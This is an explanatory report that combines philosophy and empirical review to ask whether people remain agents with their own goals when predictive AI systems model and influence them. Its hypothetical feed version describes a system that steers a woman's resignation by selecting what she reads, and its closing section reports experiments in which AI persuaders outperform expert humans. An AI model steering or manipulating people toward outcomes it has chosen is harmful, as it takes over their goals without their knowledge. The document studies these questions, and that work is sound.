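# Whether people who are modelled and influenced by predictive systems remain agents with their own goals

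## The question, and the terms needed to ask it

People build models of one another and use them to influence each other. An advertiser guesses which picture will sell a car, a parent knows which promise will get a child to bed, and a recommendation system estimates which video will keep a viewer watching. The models are rough and the influence is often deliberate, yet almost everyone still regards the buyer, the child and the viewer as agents, meaning beings who act in pursuit of goals. The question is whether that judgement would still be correct if the models were much better. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, might know in detail how a particular person would respond to anything she could read, hear or see. It is not obvious that she would still be an agent, or that the goals she pursued would still be hers.

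A single case helps to keep the issues apart. Mara is deciding whether to leave her job, and the story has four versions.

1. The forecast: a system predicts that Mara will leave, and does nothing with the prediction.
2. The message: an influencer with a rough idea of what Mara is like sends her a message that may sway her toward leaving.
3. The feed: a system with an exact model of Mara's responses selects what she reads so that she leaves.
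4. The alteration: someone alters Mara's brain so that she wants to leave.

If the message works, Mara's manager gets the same letter in all four versions, and Mara quite possibly gives the same explanation for writing it.

### Three questions about Mara

Someone who complains that Mara "has no agency" in the feed version could mean that she is not an agent at all, that the goal she acts on is not hers, or that she is neither free nor responsible. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, an entry in an essay contest on AI risk, uses "human agency" more broadly, to mean human control over the world. People could lose all of that control while each of them still chose what to cook for dinner.

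In this report, an agent is a being that pursues goals in light of what it believes. A goal is a state of things that the agent is trying to bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces the standard conception of action to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who tied acting intentionally to acting for a reason. On their early view, a reason typically combines a goal with the agent's idea of how to reach it. For example, Mara leaves because she wants her evenings back and thinks that leaving will achieve that. A sleepwalker who wanders out of the same office has, on most accounts, no such reason and is not acting as an agent at that moment.

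Anscombe and Davidson also held that one event can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. Someone who intentionally turns on a light may alert a burglar without intending to. In the feed version, Mara intentionally resigns. Her resignation carries out the system's choice, but she does not carry out that choice intentionally.

Mara can act for a goal without that goal being her own. A goal is her own if it counts as hers rather than as another's goal carried out through her. Philosophers disagree about what this takes. Some look at how her desires and values fit together now, some at how she came to have them, and some at what she would have become otherwise. A man who despises his own gambling but drives to the casino anyway shows how agency differs from ownership. He picks the route, parks the car and counts his chips in pursuit of a goal, but he disowns the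 desire behind it. J. David Velleman argued in 1992 that a person does not take part in an action merely because motives he disowns cause it. Alfred Mele replied that the person does take part, but in a defective way. Mele's view is useful in practice because it lets us ask whether the gambler is acting without first settling whether he is acting as he truly wants.

*Free Will* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats free will as a significant kind of control over one's actions. Early modern philosophers mostly saw two sides to it, being able to do otherwise and determining one's own conduct. A person can act on a goal of her own and still lack this control. The same encyclopedia's *Compatibilism* (2004) gives the example of a woman in a psychosis who acts just as she wants, with nobody in her way, while hallucinating. If she sees flames that are not there and carries her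 children out into the snow, her wish to protect them is as much her own as any other wish she has, but few people would say she acted of her own free will, or blame her.

### From prediction to direct manipulation

A prediction is a forecast of what someone will do. It need not affect what she does, and in the forecast version it has no effect. People often make such forecasts in ordinary life. Anyone who knows that a friend dislikes alcohol can predict that the friend will order a non-alcoholic drink at a restaurant, and the friend still orders it.

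Influence is any effect on what someone believes, wants or does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who has failed to give Tonya reasons for doing what he wants and might now try charm, exaggeration, guilt, nagging, or making her doubt her own judgement. The influencer who writes to Mara could use any of these, or could send her accurate figures on what other firms pay. Philosophers disagree about which kinds of influence count as manipulation, so "influence" is the safer word. One well-known proposal, from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, equates manipulation with hidden influence, but it has trouble with nagging and guilt trips, which are hard to miss.

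Steering, a narrower term, means using a model of how a person responds to select what she encounters, so that she does what the steerer has chosen. In the feed version, the system might try ten thousand reading lists on its model of Mara, record where she ends up after each, and discard every list that leaves her at her desk. It then gives the real Mara one of the remaining lists. Each article on it may be true, and she may read carefully and reason well, but the selection still steers her. The encyclopedia's entry on manipulation raises the same possibility about accurate advertising and nutrition labels. Even an exact model could not steer Mara this way if she would stay whatever she read, because the system would discard every list.

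The line between the message and the feed is blurry. An influencer who wants Mara gone and picks his words to suit her is already trying to steer her, but his model of her is inaccurate. The system has a perfect model of her, so it can steer her reliably. Much of the dispute is about whether this difference in accuracy makes any deeper difference.

Direct manipulation means altering a person's mental states by acting on the brain, bypassing perception and reasoning. The alteration version is the clear case, because Mara wakes up wanting to leave without having read anything, weighed any reasons or been persuaded.

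Direct manipulation differs from what the same entry calls "global" manipulation, the radical reprogramming of all or most of a person's mental states, which writers on free will often imagine. "Global" describes how much changes, and "direct" describes how the change is made. Someone could give Mara a single new desire by acting on her brain and leave the rest of her as it was. A system that chose everything she read for twenty years might turn her into a very different woman without acting on her brain directly. Steering someone into a single resignation is therefore a different act from turning her into someone else, even where the same tools could do both.

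### Determinism, and the two views about it

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes this thesis from predictability. The two sound alike largely because of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in the early nineteenth century imagined an intelligence that knew every force and position in the universe and could calculate the whole future. But a chaotic system can obey deterministic laws and still be impossible to forecast with finite computing power. And if the world has real chance in it, some parts of it may still be very easy to forecast, possibly including a person of settled habits. So a system could forecast Mara's resignation correctly whether or not determinism is true.

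Neither idea is the same as fate, the view that some events will happen no matter what anyone does. In the forecast version, the system predicts that Mara will leave because of how she will weigh her evenings against her salary. If she were going to weigh them differently, an accurate system would have made a different forecast.

Compatibilism is the view that free and responsible action is possible even if determinism is true. Incompatibilists deny this and raise two worries. If the past and the laws of nature allow only one future, then Mara could not have stayed. And if the causes of her resignation reach back to before her birth, then she is not its ultimate source. Compatibilists answer the first worry by saying that she could have stayed in the sense that matters, or that freedom doesn't require the ability to do otherwise. They answer the second by saying that nobody needs to be the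 ultimate source of anything to be free.

Determinism cannot by itself explain why the alteration seems worse than the forecast, because if it is true, it is true in every version of the story. The laws of nature fix Mara's resignation whether she is left undisturbed or altered. An incompatibilist who accepts determinism will conclude that she is free in none of the versions. A compatibilist who thinks she is free in some but not others has to explain what differs between them.

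### Agency as one ingredient of freedom

In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List, a philosopher at LMU Munich, connects agency and freedom by proposing that a being has free will if it meets three conditions. The paper is about artificial systems, but the conditions come from his earlier book, *Why Free Will is Real*, and he applies them to people, animals and machines.

The first is intentional agency, which a being has when it acts in a goal-directed way on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List treats beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of how things are to be or as rankings of such outcomes.

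The next condition, alternative possibilities, requires that the being could take different courses of action. List is a compatibilist, so he has to explain how this could hold in a deterministic world, and he does so by distinguishing levels of description. If we describe Mara neuron by neuron, perhaps only one next step is possible. But a description of her as a person, with beliefs, wants and options, is coarser and fits many arrangements of neurons, some of which lead to her leaving and others to her staying. Both courses are therefore open to her at the level at which people explain one another's choices. Not every compatibilist thinks this condition is needed. Daniel Dennett pointed to Martin Luther, who supposedly said that he could do no other, yet whose stand we still count as free. List answers that Luther could have recanted but was unwilling to sacrifice his values.

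The remaining condition is causal control, which means that the being's intentions must make the difference to what it does. List gives two tests for this, and Mara's handing in the letter passes both. She would not have done it without the intention, and with the same intention she would still have done it in other, similar circumstances. A knee jerk under a doctor's hammer does not meet the condition, because no intention makes the difference to whether the knee moves.

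On this account, agency is thus necessary but not sufficient for freedom. List says that a person who acts under compulsion, or while drunk, presumably does not meet all the conditions for free will, though such a person can clearly be pursuing a goal. He also distinguishes free will from moral responsibility, which additionally requires a capacity for moral thought. He thinks great apes plausibly have free will but largely lack that capacity.

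The altered Mara is an awkward case for the three conditions. She has beliefs and a desire, she could stay or go in List's sense, and her intention makes the difference to whether the letter reaches her manager. None of the conditions concerns where the desire came from, and List explicitly does not require free people to control everything that shaped them, since nobody could meet that requirement. Taken literally, the conditions seem to count her as free, though List allows that they may need fine-tuning. Anyone who finds this result unacceptable will have to add a requirement, either about the origin of the desire or about how it fits with the rest of what she wants.

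### The main positions

One view is that people can be modelled well and influenced effectively without losing any agency. *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, an essay from an online forum, argues that a superintelligence does not remove a person's agency merely by knowing, influencing or carrying out what she will do, any more than the laws of physics remove it. But the essay holds that if something rewrites a brain into something else, the new brain's decisions are not legitimate decisions of the original human. Harry Frankfurt went further. In a passage reproduced in the supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, he wrote that a manipulator might give someone an entirely new character, and that the person would then be morally responsible for the choices that followed from it.

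Others think people remain agents but may lose ownership of their goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* notes that an agent can determine how she will act "without really being in control", and that some influences undermine her authority over her own conduct. On this view, in the feed version Mara does decide to leave, but it is an open question whose goal she is serving.

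A stronger claim is that some kinds of control remove agency itself, at least for the act in question. Thomas Reid held in 1788 that if another being determines a person's will, whether directly or through instruments under its direction, the determination is that being's own deed. On this view, the resignation would not be Mara's act in the alteration version. It might not be hers in the feed version either, depending on whether a well-chosen reading list counts as an instrument. One could take the milder view that only direct manipulation removes agency.

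Finally, a person may keep both agency and ownership and still be dominated, that is, subject to another's power to interfere with her at will, whether or not the other uses it. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is "Control" of a Superintelligence Possible?* comes close to this with the example of a system that arranges the inputs to his decisions so finely that he sips his water at the best possible second. He would call that a total loss of human control, "though not necessarily a loss of human agency". People who worry about domination can accept the first view's whole account of agency and still object. They may even object to the forecast version, in which the system does not act on its prediction, if the system could interfere at any time.

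## The argument that finer modelling changes nothing essential

The argument that Mara is still an agent in the feed version begins with how people live now and has four premises.

1. Other people and institutions already model each person and partly control what she does.
2. She is an agent with her own goals all the same.
3. A superintelligence would differ from them only in the precision of its model and its control.
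4. Precision alone does not decide whether someone is an agent.
5. So a person whom a superintelligence models and controls finely is still an agent.

"Control" here means influence that someone exerts to get a particular result, and it is partial because it often fails. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows, because an agent is still an agent when the only change in her situation has no bearing on agency. An opponent has to reject a premise or show that one is weaker than it looks.

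Premise 4 is easiest to accept for prediction, because the accuracy of a model is a fact about the modeller. Suppose an overnight upgrade to the system in the forecast version raises the accuracy of its forecasts of Mara from 70 to 99 percent. Mara has not changed. She has the same beliefs, still wants her evenings back, and will write the same letter for the same reasons.

Thomas Aquinas considered a theological version of this case in the thirteenth century, when he asked whether people could be free in the presence of an all-knowing God. According to *Agency engineering*, a forum post on AI and human intentions, he answered that they could, mostly because his God was not interested in interfering. On that reading, Aquinas was discussing the forecast version with a perfect forecaster. *Agency engineering* adds that some of the AI systems that learn to predict behaviour will be interested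 in interfering, so his answer does not cover them.

The claim about control needs a separate defence, because a better model lets a system choose better what Mara reads, and what she reads changes her. But the change comes from the reading, so an article that a system picked out of ten thousand affects her just as it would if a friend had sent it on a hunch. If she weighs the friend's article and remains an agent, it is hard to see how the system's search could make her weighing of its article any less real. This is a good argument about one article, but it is less clear whether it extends to everything she reads for twenty years.

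### Skinner and Rogers on existing control

The psychologist B. F. Skinner defended something close to premises 1 and 3 long before AI made the question pressing. In September 1956, he debated Carl Rogers, a psychotherapist known for letting clients direct their own therapy, at the American Psychological Association's meeting in Chicago. *Science* printed the exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior*.

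Skinner, a behaviourist, explained conduct by a person's surroundings and past rather than by inner choices. He held that parents, teachers and governments control people all the time. Most people condemn coercion and compulsion but accept inducement and persuasion. Dooley recounts in *Kuhn and Psychology* that Skinner replied that all four are techniques of control and differ only in how effective or conspicuous they are. He thought people tolerate the weak and inconspicuous ones because these preserve an illusion of choice. So for Skinner the question was who should control whom and by what methods. He expected despotic forms of control to be among the first discarded under a science of behaviour.

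Skinner's views fit the argument poorly, because he did not accept premise 2 in its ordinary sense. He thought that forces acting on a person start her actions, and that people call an action capricious only when they have not yet found its cause. Someone who shares this outlook can reverse the argument: a finely controlled person is plainly not an agent, she differs from people today only in how precisely she is controlled, so people today are not agents either. Logic alone cannot decide between the two versions. But explanations by goals still work when the goals have causes, which supports premise 2. Mara's wish for free evenings explains why she leaves, however her history produced it, so Skinner could be right about every cause of her behaviour without showing that she has no goals.

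Rogers did not dispute that control was possible, or even that behaviour, looked at scientifically, is best understood as the result of prior causes. His first objection was that a science of behaviour can be used to compare methods of control but not to determine whether anyone should be controlling people, because that purpose comes from outside the science. Similarly, a metallurgist can say which steel will hold up a bridge, but only after somebody has decided to build one. This is a good objection to Skinner's plan to use science to decide what is right, but it does not bear on the claim that a controlled person is still an agent.

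Rogers's other objection came from therapy. He said that clients become submissive, defensive and rigid when a therapist controls and manipulates them, and more open, creative and flexible when the therapist refuses to. He thought responsible choice was as prominent a fact of life as the causes of behaviour. Skinner answered that when a therapist gives up control, it passes to the rest of the client's world, not to the client's "self". The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *About Behaviorism, Chapter 11* gives his later, blunter version, that one can help a person only by arranging an environment that exerts control.

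Dooley concludes that the two men talked past each other, since each judged the other's evidence by his own idea of what psychology is. But they agreed more than that suggests. Rogers's *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior*, written in the same period, describes a therapist's warmth and acceptance as conditions that predictably make clients more confident and self-directing. By his own account, then, a therapist who refuses to control a client still influences the client in a direction the therapist can foresee. Rogers's point holds if we read it as distinguishing kinds of influence by whether they leave a person easier or harder to manage afterwards.

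Rogers supported this with a study by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield, who led people to believe that everyone else in their group had given an obviously wrong answer. The false majority strongly influenced about a third of the responses. Some people gave way on almost every item, while others hardly moved. Those who held out were more confident and less defensive. Rogers thought they resembled people from democratic homes or successful therapy, though he admitted that this generalisation was somewhat speculative. If he was right, an influencer's precision is only one of the things that matter. Someone with an exact model of Mara could use it to make her more independent, or to make her someone who gives way on every item.

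Rogers also appealed to experience. Time's *Skinner's Utopia* quotes him as saying that an inner experience of choice exists "over and above the circumstances which control all of us". This appeal is of little help here, because Mara could have that experience in all four versions of her story, including the one in which someone has altered her brain.

Skinner defines "control" too broadly to give premise 1 much content. When he says that control passes from the therapist to the client's surroundings, he counts the client's job, family and weather as controllers. The premise is true under that definition, but it doesn't distinguish a system that picks an outcome and works toward it from the weather, which has no aims. The premise can't rely on the authority of Skinner's laboratory work either. Noam Chomsky, writing in The New York Review of Books, insisted on separating Skinner's speculations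 about human behaviour from his experiments on conditioning. Rogers's own examples support the premise without the broad definition or the experiments. They include sales campaigns that appeal to motives the buyers do not know they have, and a written test that identifies which department store employees will be dishonest. Those are cases of modelling and deliberate influence in the ordinary sense, and nobody thinks the shoppers or the shop staff have stopped being agents.

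### The comparison with physical law

So far the argument extrapolates from control that often fails to control that never fails. Two posts on the forum LessWrong avoid this by starting from the second case. *Superintelligence Can’t Solve the Problem of Deciding What You’ll Do* appeared in 2024, and *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World*, which its author calls another attempt at the first, followed in 2025. Together they are the closest thing to a published statement of the argument.

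The argument starts from physics. Every movement of Mara's hand as she signs her letter obeys physical law exactly, but she still decides to sign. If control this complete leaves the decision hers, then complete control does not by itself take decisions away from people. The 2025 post treats a superintelligence and the laws of physics as two instances of the old puzzle about free will and determinism. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a related post, adds that a superintelligence could reshape the whole world without coercing anyone, because one of its aims might be to avoid coercion.

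The comparison rests on the 2025 post's claim that, although agency over an action requires some influence over it, one party does not automatically lose influence when another gains it. Mara and the chemistry of her neurons both have complete influence over whether she signs, in the sense that a difference in either could have produced a different result. Likewise, a system could learn what she will do, or even do it for her, and her decision could still determine the outcome. If an assistant knows Mara's mind well enough to post her resignation before she asks, she has still resigned, provided he would not have posted it if she had been going to stay.

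People who think determinism rules out freedom will not accept the starting case, but they can still accept that the superintelligence makes no difference. A commenter on *Agency engineering* argued that a perfect predictor could exist only in a deterministic universe, and that people in such a universe do not lose their freedom when someone predicts them, because they never had any.

A compatibilist has a different reason to hesitate. Unlike physical law, the system in the feed version has a model of Mara and a preference about where she works. The comparison shows that someone can be an agent even if her actions are completely caused, but it leaves open whether this holds when the cause is something with a plan.

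### The comparison with a compiler

The 2024 post claims that a superintelligence could work out or carry out a person's decisions without making them, and supports this by comparing the superintelligence to an optimizing compiler. A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write, into machine code that a computer can run. An optimizing compiler also looks for quicker ways to get the same result.

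Suppose a programmer writes instructions to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100, one at a time, and print the total. An optimizing compiler may work out that the answer is always 5,050 and produce machine code that simply prints it. The computer performs none of the hundred additions. The source code still explains the output, because if the programmer changes 100 to 200 and recompiles, the computer prints 20,100. The post notes that this dependence holds even if someone has since erased the source code, because the machine code still does what the source code meant.

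The author then applies this to people. Proteins and synapses are like machine code, a clumsy implementation of a person whom we would describe by what she thinks and wants. A superintelligence could implement her better than her cells do, and could work out what she will decide faster than she can. It would still be working out *her* decision, and would have to get a different answer if she were different. The 2025 post states the condition more strictly, saying that a computer that departs from a program at any step is running something else.

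But the comparison has a limit, because most programs take inputs. Suppose a program asks the user for a number and prints the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to that number. The source code fixes what the computer prints for each number, but the user chooses the number, so someone who wants to see 20,100 can type 200 without changing the code. In the feed version, the system likewise leaves Mara's way of responding unchanged and chooses what she responds to. This is why several commenters on the 2024 post objected that whoever controls the context controls the choice.

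The author answers by identifying a person with her whole response pattern, meaning everything she would do across all the situations she might meet. A system that shows her one contrived reading list learns, or uses, only a small part of that pattern. The 2025 post concedes that different influences could lead the same person down very different paths, so it looks for her legitimate decisions in a collection of hypothetical life stories that excludes pathological ones. This standard is much more demanding than the argument's conclusion, which is only that she is still an agent. In the feed version, Mara could be an agent and still not be making the decision that such a collection would attribute to her.

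Both posts also set the worst cases aside at the start. The 2024 post argues that a person can decide things only if she exists in an environment where she can function, and that a superintelligence that overwrites her has broken that condition. The author treats subtle manipulation and social influence the same way when they change her into something else. If the manipulation is strong enough, she is "no longer present". One commenter asked what becomes of someone who obeys a cult leader in everything, and thought that the follower is in a sense absent but still chooses to obey and could revoke that choice. Excluding these cases creates a serious difficulty. If every case of overpowering influence counts as the person's absence, then no such influence can ever be a counterexample, and "her decisions remain hers" becomes true by definition. To be a claim about the world, it needs an independent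 account of when a person is no longer present.

### Where the positions part

The argument shows that even if a system has an extremely fine model of Mara, it does not follow from this alone that she is not an agent. That nearly settles the forecast version. For the other versions, the argument leaves three gaps, and the rival positions differ on how to fill them.

One gap in the argument is that Premise 3 treats a superintelligence as differing from an advertiser only in precision. A superintelligence might also use methods that no advertiser can, such as giving Mara a desire by acting on her brain, which is a different kind of influence from a letter, however precise. Some existing methods may not preserve agency either. Rogers believed that interrogators in Soviet purge trials and Communist China had used the principles of psychotherapy in reverse to break down prisoners' personalities,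 though he said he knew of no objective research confirming this. He also described experiments at McGill University in which healthy volunteers lay still with translucent goggles over their eyes and their hearing and touch muffled. Within 48 hours many of them were hallucinating. The experimenters had changed only what reached the volunteers' senses, so influence that works through ordinary perception can still disrupt someone's reasoning. Premise 2 is convincing about the influence of advertisements and parents, but it does not show that every method of control now in use preserves agency, let alone every method a superintelligence might find.

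The argument also leaves a gap between being an agent and having goals of one's own. Premise 2 mentions both, but premise 4 and the conclusion mention only agency. To conclude that people also keep their own goals, a defender would need to add the premise that precision does not determine whose goals a person is pursuing. That premise is easier to doubt, because a more precise influencer can bring more of someone's life into line with the influencer's purposes. *Agency engineering* describes people who feel in control while others have selected many or all of their goals, leaving them to choose only the means. These people plan and act on their beliefs, so they meet any test for agency that the argument uses. A defender can reply that nobody chooses their first goals unaided, and that people take many of their goals from family, class and party. Both sides can accept this and still disagree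 about whether the goals belong to the people who have them.

The last gap is about degree. "Precision alone does not decide" could mean that no single improvement in a model turns an agent into a non-agent, or that no amount of improvement ever does. The conclusion needs the second, stronger claim, which does not follow from the first. Similarly, no single grain of sand turns a few grains into a heap, but enough grains do make a heap. An influencer who gets his way with Mara one time in fifty is an annoyance, but if he gets his way every time, on every subject, for the rest of her life, it is reasonable to suspect a difference in kind as well as degree.

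The defender can fairly ask what that something is. For anyone who accepts the comparison with physics, it cannot be complete reliability alone, because physical law never fails either and Mara is an agent under it. An opponent who accepts the comparison has to argue that the difference is the purpose the reliability serves, since every one of her choices would now turn out as someone else had planned.

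## How well people can be predicted and influenced today

The argument that finer modelling changes nothing essential assumes that people can already be modelled and controlled, but only roughly. How roughly is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for modelling and control. A system could forecast Mara's resignation without being able to affect it, and a good persuader could talk her into resigning without knowing much about her. The feed version of her story is possible only if a system can both predict and influence Mara in particular.

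### Predicting a group and predicting a person

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and knows that about 120 of them resign every year. It can forecast next year's total fairly closely without knowing who will leave. If it predicts that everyone will stay, it will be right for about 880 of them. That is 88% accuracy, but the method misses everyone who leaves and doesn't distinguish one employee from another. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless we know how accurate it would be to make the same prediction for everyone.

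Matthew Salganik and colleagues ran the best-known test of forecasts about individuals, reported in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (2020). Their Fragile Families Challenge gave 160 research teams data on more than 4,000 US families, with thousands of facts about each from the birth of a child to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes for when the child was 15, including school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had faced eviction. The organisers checked the forecasts against outcomes they had withheld. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 is a perfect forecast, the best entries scored about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a simple statistical model that used four facts about each family.

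This result shows that a lot of data about someone need not produce a good forecast, but it does not show that lives are unpredictable in principle. A survey can miss a teacher or an illness that changed someone's life, and a few thousand families may be too few for a complicated method to learn from. The forecasts also looked six years ahead, and it is surely easier to predict whether Mara will resign next week than where she will be living in six years.

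### Simulating particular people

Researchers can now also give a detailed description of a person to a large language model, an AI system trained on huge amounts of text, and ask it to answer questions as that person would. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) did this for 1,052 US adults. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life story and views. The participants also answered the General Social Survey (a long-running survey of American attitudes), filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

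The interviews date from 2024, but the newest version of the paper uses a 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, to simulate the participants. The researchers gave the model a person's interview, survey answers or both, withheld the answer it had to predict, and compared its prediction with the real answer. The table gives the model's accuracy on the General Social Survey. The last column divides each accuracy by 79.5%, the rate at which participants repeated their answers two weeks later.

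| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
| Simulation from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Simulation from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The participants' own earlier answers | 79.5% | 100% |

The relative score accounts for people's own inconsistency. Mara's answers from two weeks ago would match her new ones only about 80% of the time, so it would be unfair to expect a simulation of her to reach 100%. But a relative score of 92% sounds like an almost perfect copy of a person, even though giving everyone the most common answer scores 75%. The best simulation covers about two-thirds of the distance between that baseline and people's own consistency. This seems the fairest summary because it counts only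 the accuracy gained from information about the person.

A system can also predict people's answers better than their own previous answers do. Suppose Mara has a 90% chance of saying yes each time she answers a survey question about whether she trusts the press, independently of her earlier answers. Her previous answer will then match her next one 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a system that always predicts "yes" will be right 90% of the time. A system could therefore have a relative score of 100% without having found everything there is to know about her.

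The simulations did much worse on the economic games, such as the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum of money to share with someone else. Park and colleagues put all the choices on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from the person's real choice. Simulations that used both the two-hour interview and the long survey were off by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 error from predicting the average choice for everyone. The participants' own choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21. Mara also gives something up by resigning, so this result may be more relevant to her than the survey answers, although small games with strangers are very different from a decision about a career.

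Several of the researchers have a commercial interest in the method. Three of them co-founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, after they had designed the study and collected the data.

### Digital twins and new questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about "digital twins", language models that have detailed information about a real person and answer in that person's place. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, they built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. Of these people, 1,784 then took part in 19 new studies, and the twins answered the same questions. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular news article or apply for a particular job.

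Peng and colleagues scored each digital twin's answer as one minus its distance from the real person's answer, measured as a share of the scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the scale and scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, but the measure is generous, since random answers scored 0.629. The same language model scored 0.734 with no information about the person and 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts, so adding hundreds of answers from each person improved accuracy by almost nothing.

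The extra information in the full twins helped more with telling people apart. For each outcome, the researchers measured the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high when people who give higher answers have twins who do too. The average correlation was about 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for twins with only demographic facts. A correlation of 0.20 means the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people.

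Giving a model more information can improve the correlation between its predictions and people's actual answers without making the predictions more accurate. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only their demographics predicts 3 for both, so each prediction is off by one point. A model given more information predicts 3 and 5, which are also off by one point each but put the two people in the right order. The right order is enough for an advertiser who wants to find the thousand most likely buyers, but not for someone who wants to know what a particular person will do.

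The two groups used different measures and models, which explains some of the disagreement. But a newer model alone probably would not have made the twins accurate, since Peng and colleagues tried several, including Gemini 3 Pro, and their best correlation was 0.23. The type of question seems to matter more. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly stated the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues deliberately asked about new situations, where a person's past answers are a less direct guide.

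Park and colleagues also repeated one of the tests from the digital twin study on 200 of their own participants. When a simulation was given only a person's demographics, its answers matched those of a generic simulation, given no personal information, 75% of the time and the real person's answers 61% of the time. When the interview and survey were added, its answers matched the generic simulation's 64% of the time and the real person's 73% of the time. So detailed information can produce a model of an individual rather than of a type, at least for questions about attitudes.

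Predictions about groups are not always good either. The digital twins' average answer differed from the average human answer by about a third of a standard deviation, and Peng and colleagues estimate that asking ten real people would be about as accurate. Park and colleagues tested whether their simulations would react to five experiments as the participants did. The simulations were good at predicting which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, but they typically exaggerated the size of the effects almost fivefold, and five experiments is a very small sample. A government that relied on such a simulation might correctly choose the more effective of two campaigns but badly misjudge how many people it would influence.

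### Predicting the next choice in an experiment

The most accurate predictions of what people do, as opposed to what they say, come from the narrower setting of psychology experiments. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on the results of 160 experiments. About 60,000 people had made more than 10 million choices in these experiments. In one common type of task, a person chooses repeatedly between options that pay different amounts and has to learn which is better.

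Centaur's developers tested it on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whose data they had kept out of its training. For every choice, Centaur assigned probabilities to the options, given the instructions and what the person had done so far. The score is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the option the person chose, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had developed for individual tasks 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to giving a probability of about 64% to what the person actually did, and 0.56 to about 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the team could compare them. It also beat them on a version of a known task that replaced spaceships with magic carpets.

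This is a clear improvement, but the test is much easier than forecasting Mara's resignation because Centaur predicts each step from the person's earlier steps in the same task. Binz and colleagues also ran it without a human, using only its own earlier choices as input. In a task that separates two styles of learning, its runs included both styles and mixtures of them, in a similar pattern to the human results. Centaur can therefore simulate a realistic group of people, but the test did not match simulated runs to particular people, so it is again evidence about groups.

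It is also unclear what Centaur has learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) altered the text that Centaur receives on four of the tasks where it does best. They removed the task instructions in one condition and replaced them with an instruction to answer "J" every time in another. Centaur still predicted the human choices better than the specialised models did on all four tasks, although someone following the new instruction would have answered only "J". When they removed everything except the sequence of choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their answers, instead of understanding the task.

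That conclusion may be too strong, because Centaur did best with the original text and so must have used some of the information in it. But the experiment does show that a system can predict someone's choices without representing her reasons for them. If Mara's colleague has noticed that she always changes jobs after three years, he may forecast her resignation correctly without knowing that she wants her evenings back. But he could not rely on that pattern if something unusual happened in the third year. Similarly, a system choosing what Mara reads would need to predict how she would respond to articles she had never seen, and a pattern in her past choices may not reveal that.

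### Persuasion in conversation

Influence has progressed much further than the prediction of individuals. In February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content in experiments. Later that year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI was clearly more persuasive than skilled human persuaders, based on four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

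In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The researchers measured persuasion as the difference from this control group, in percentage points.

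| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | How much more the AI achieved (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before their second attempt, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

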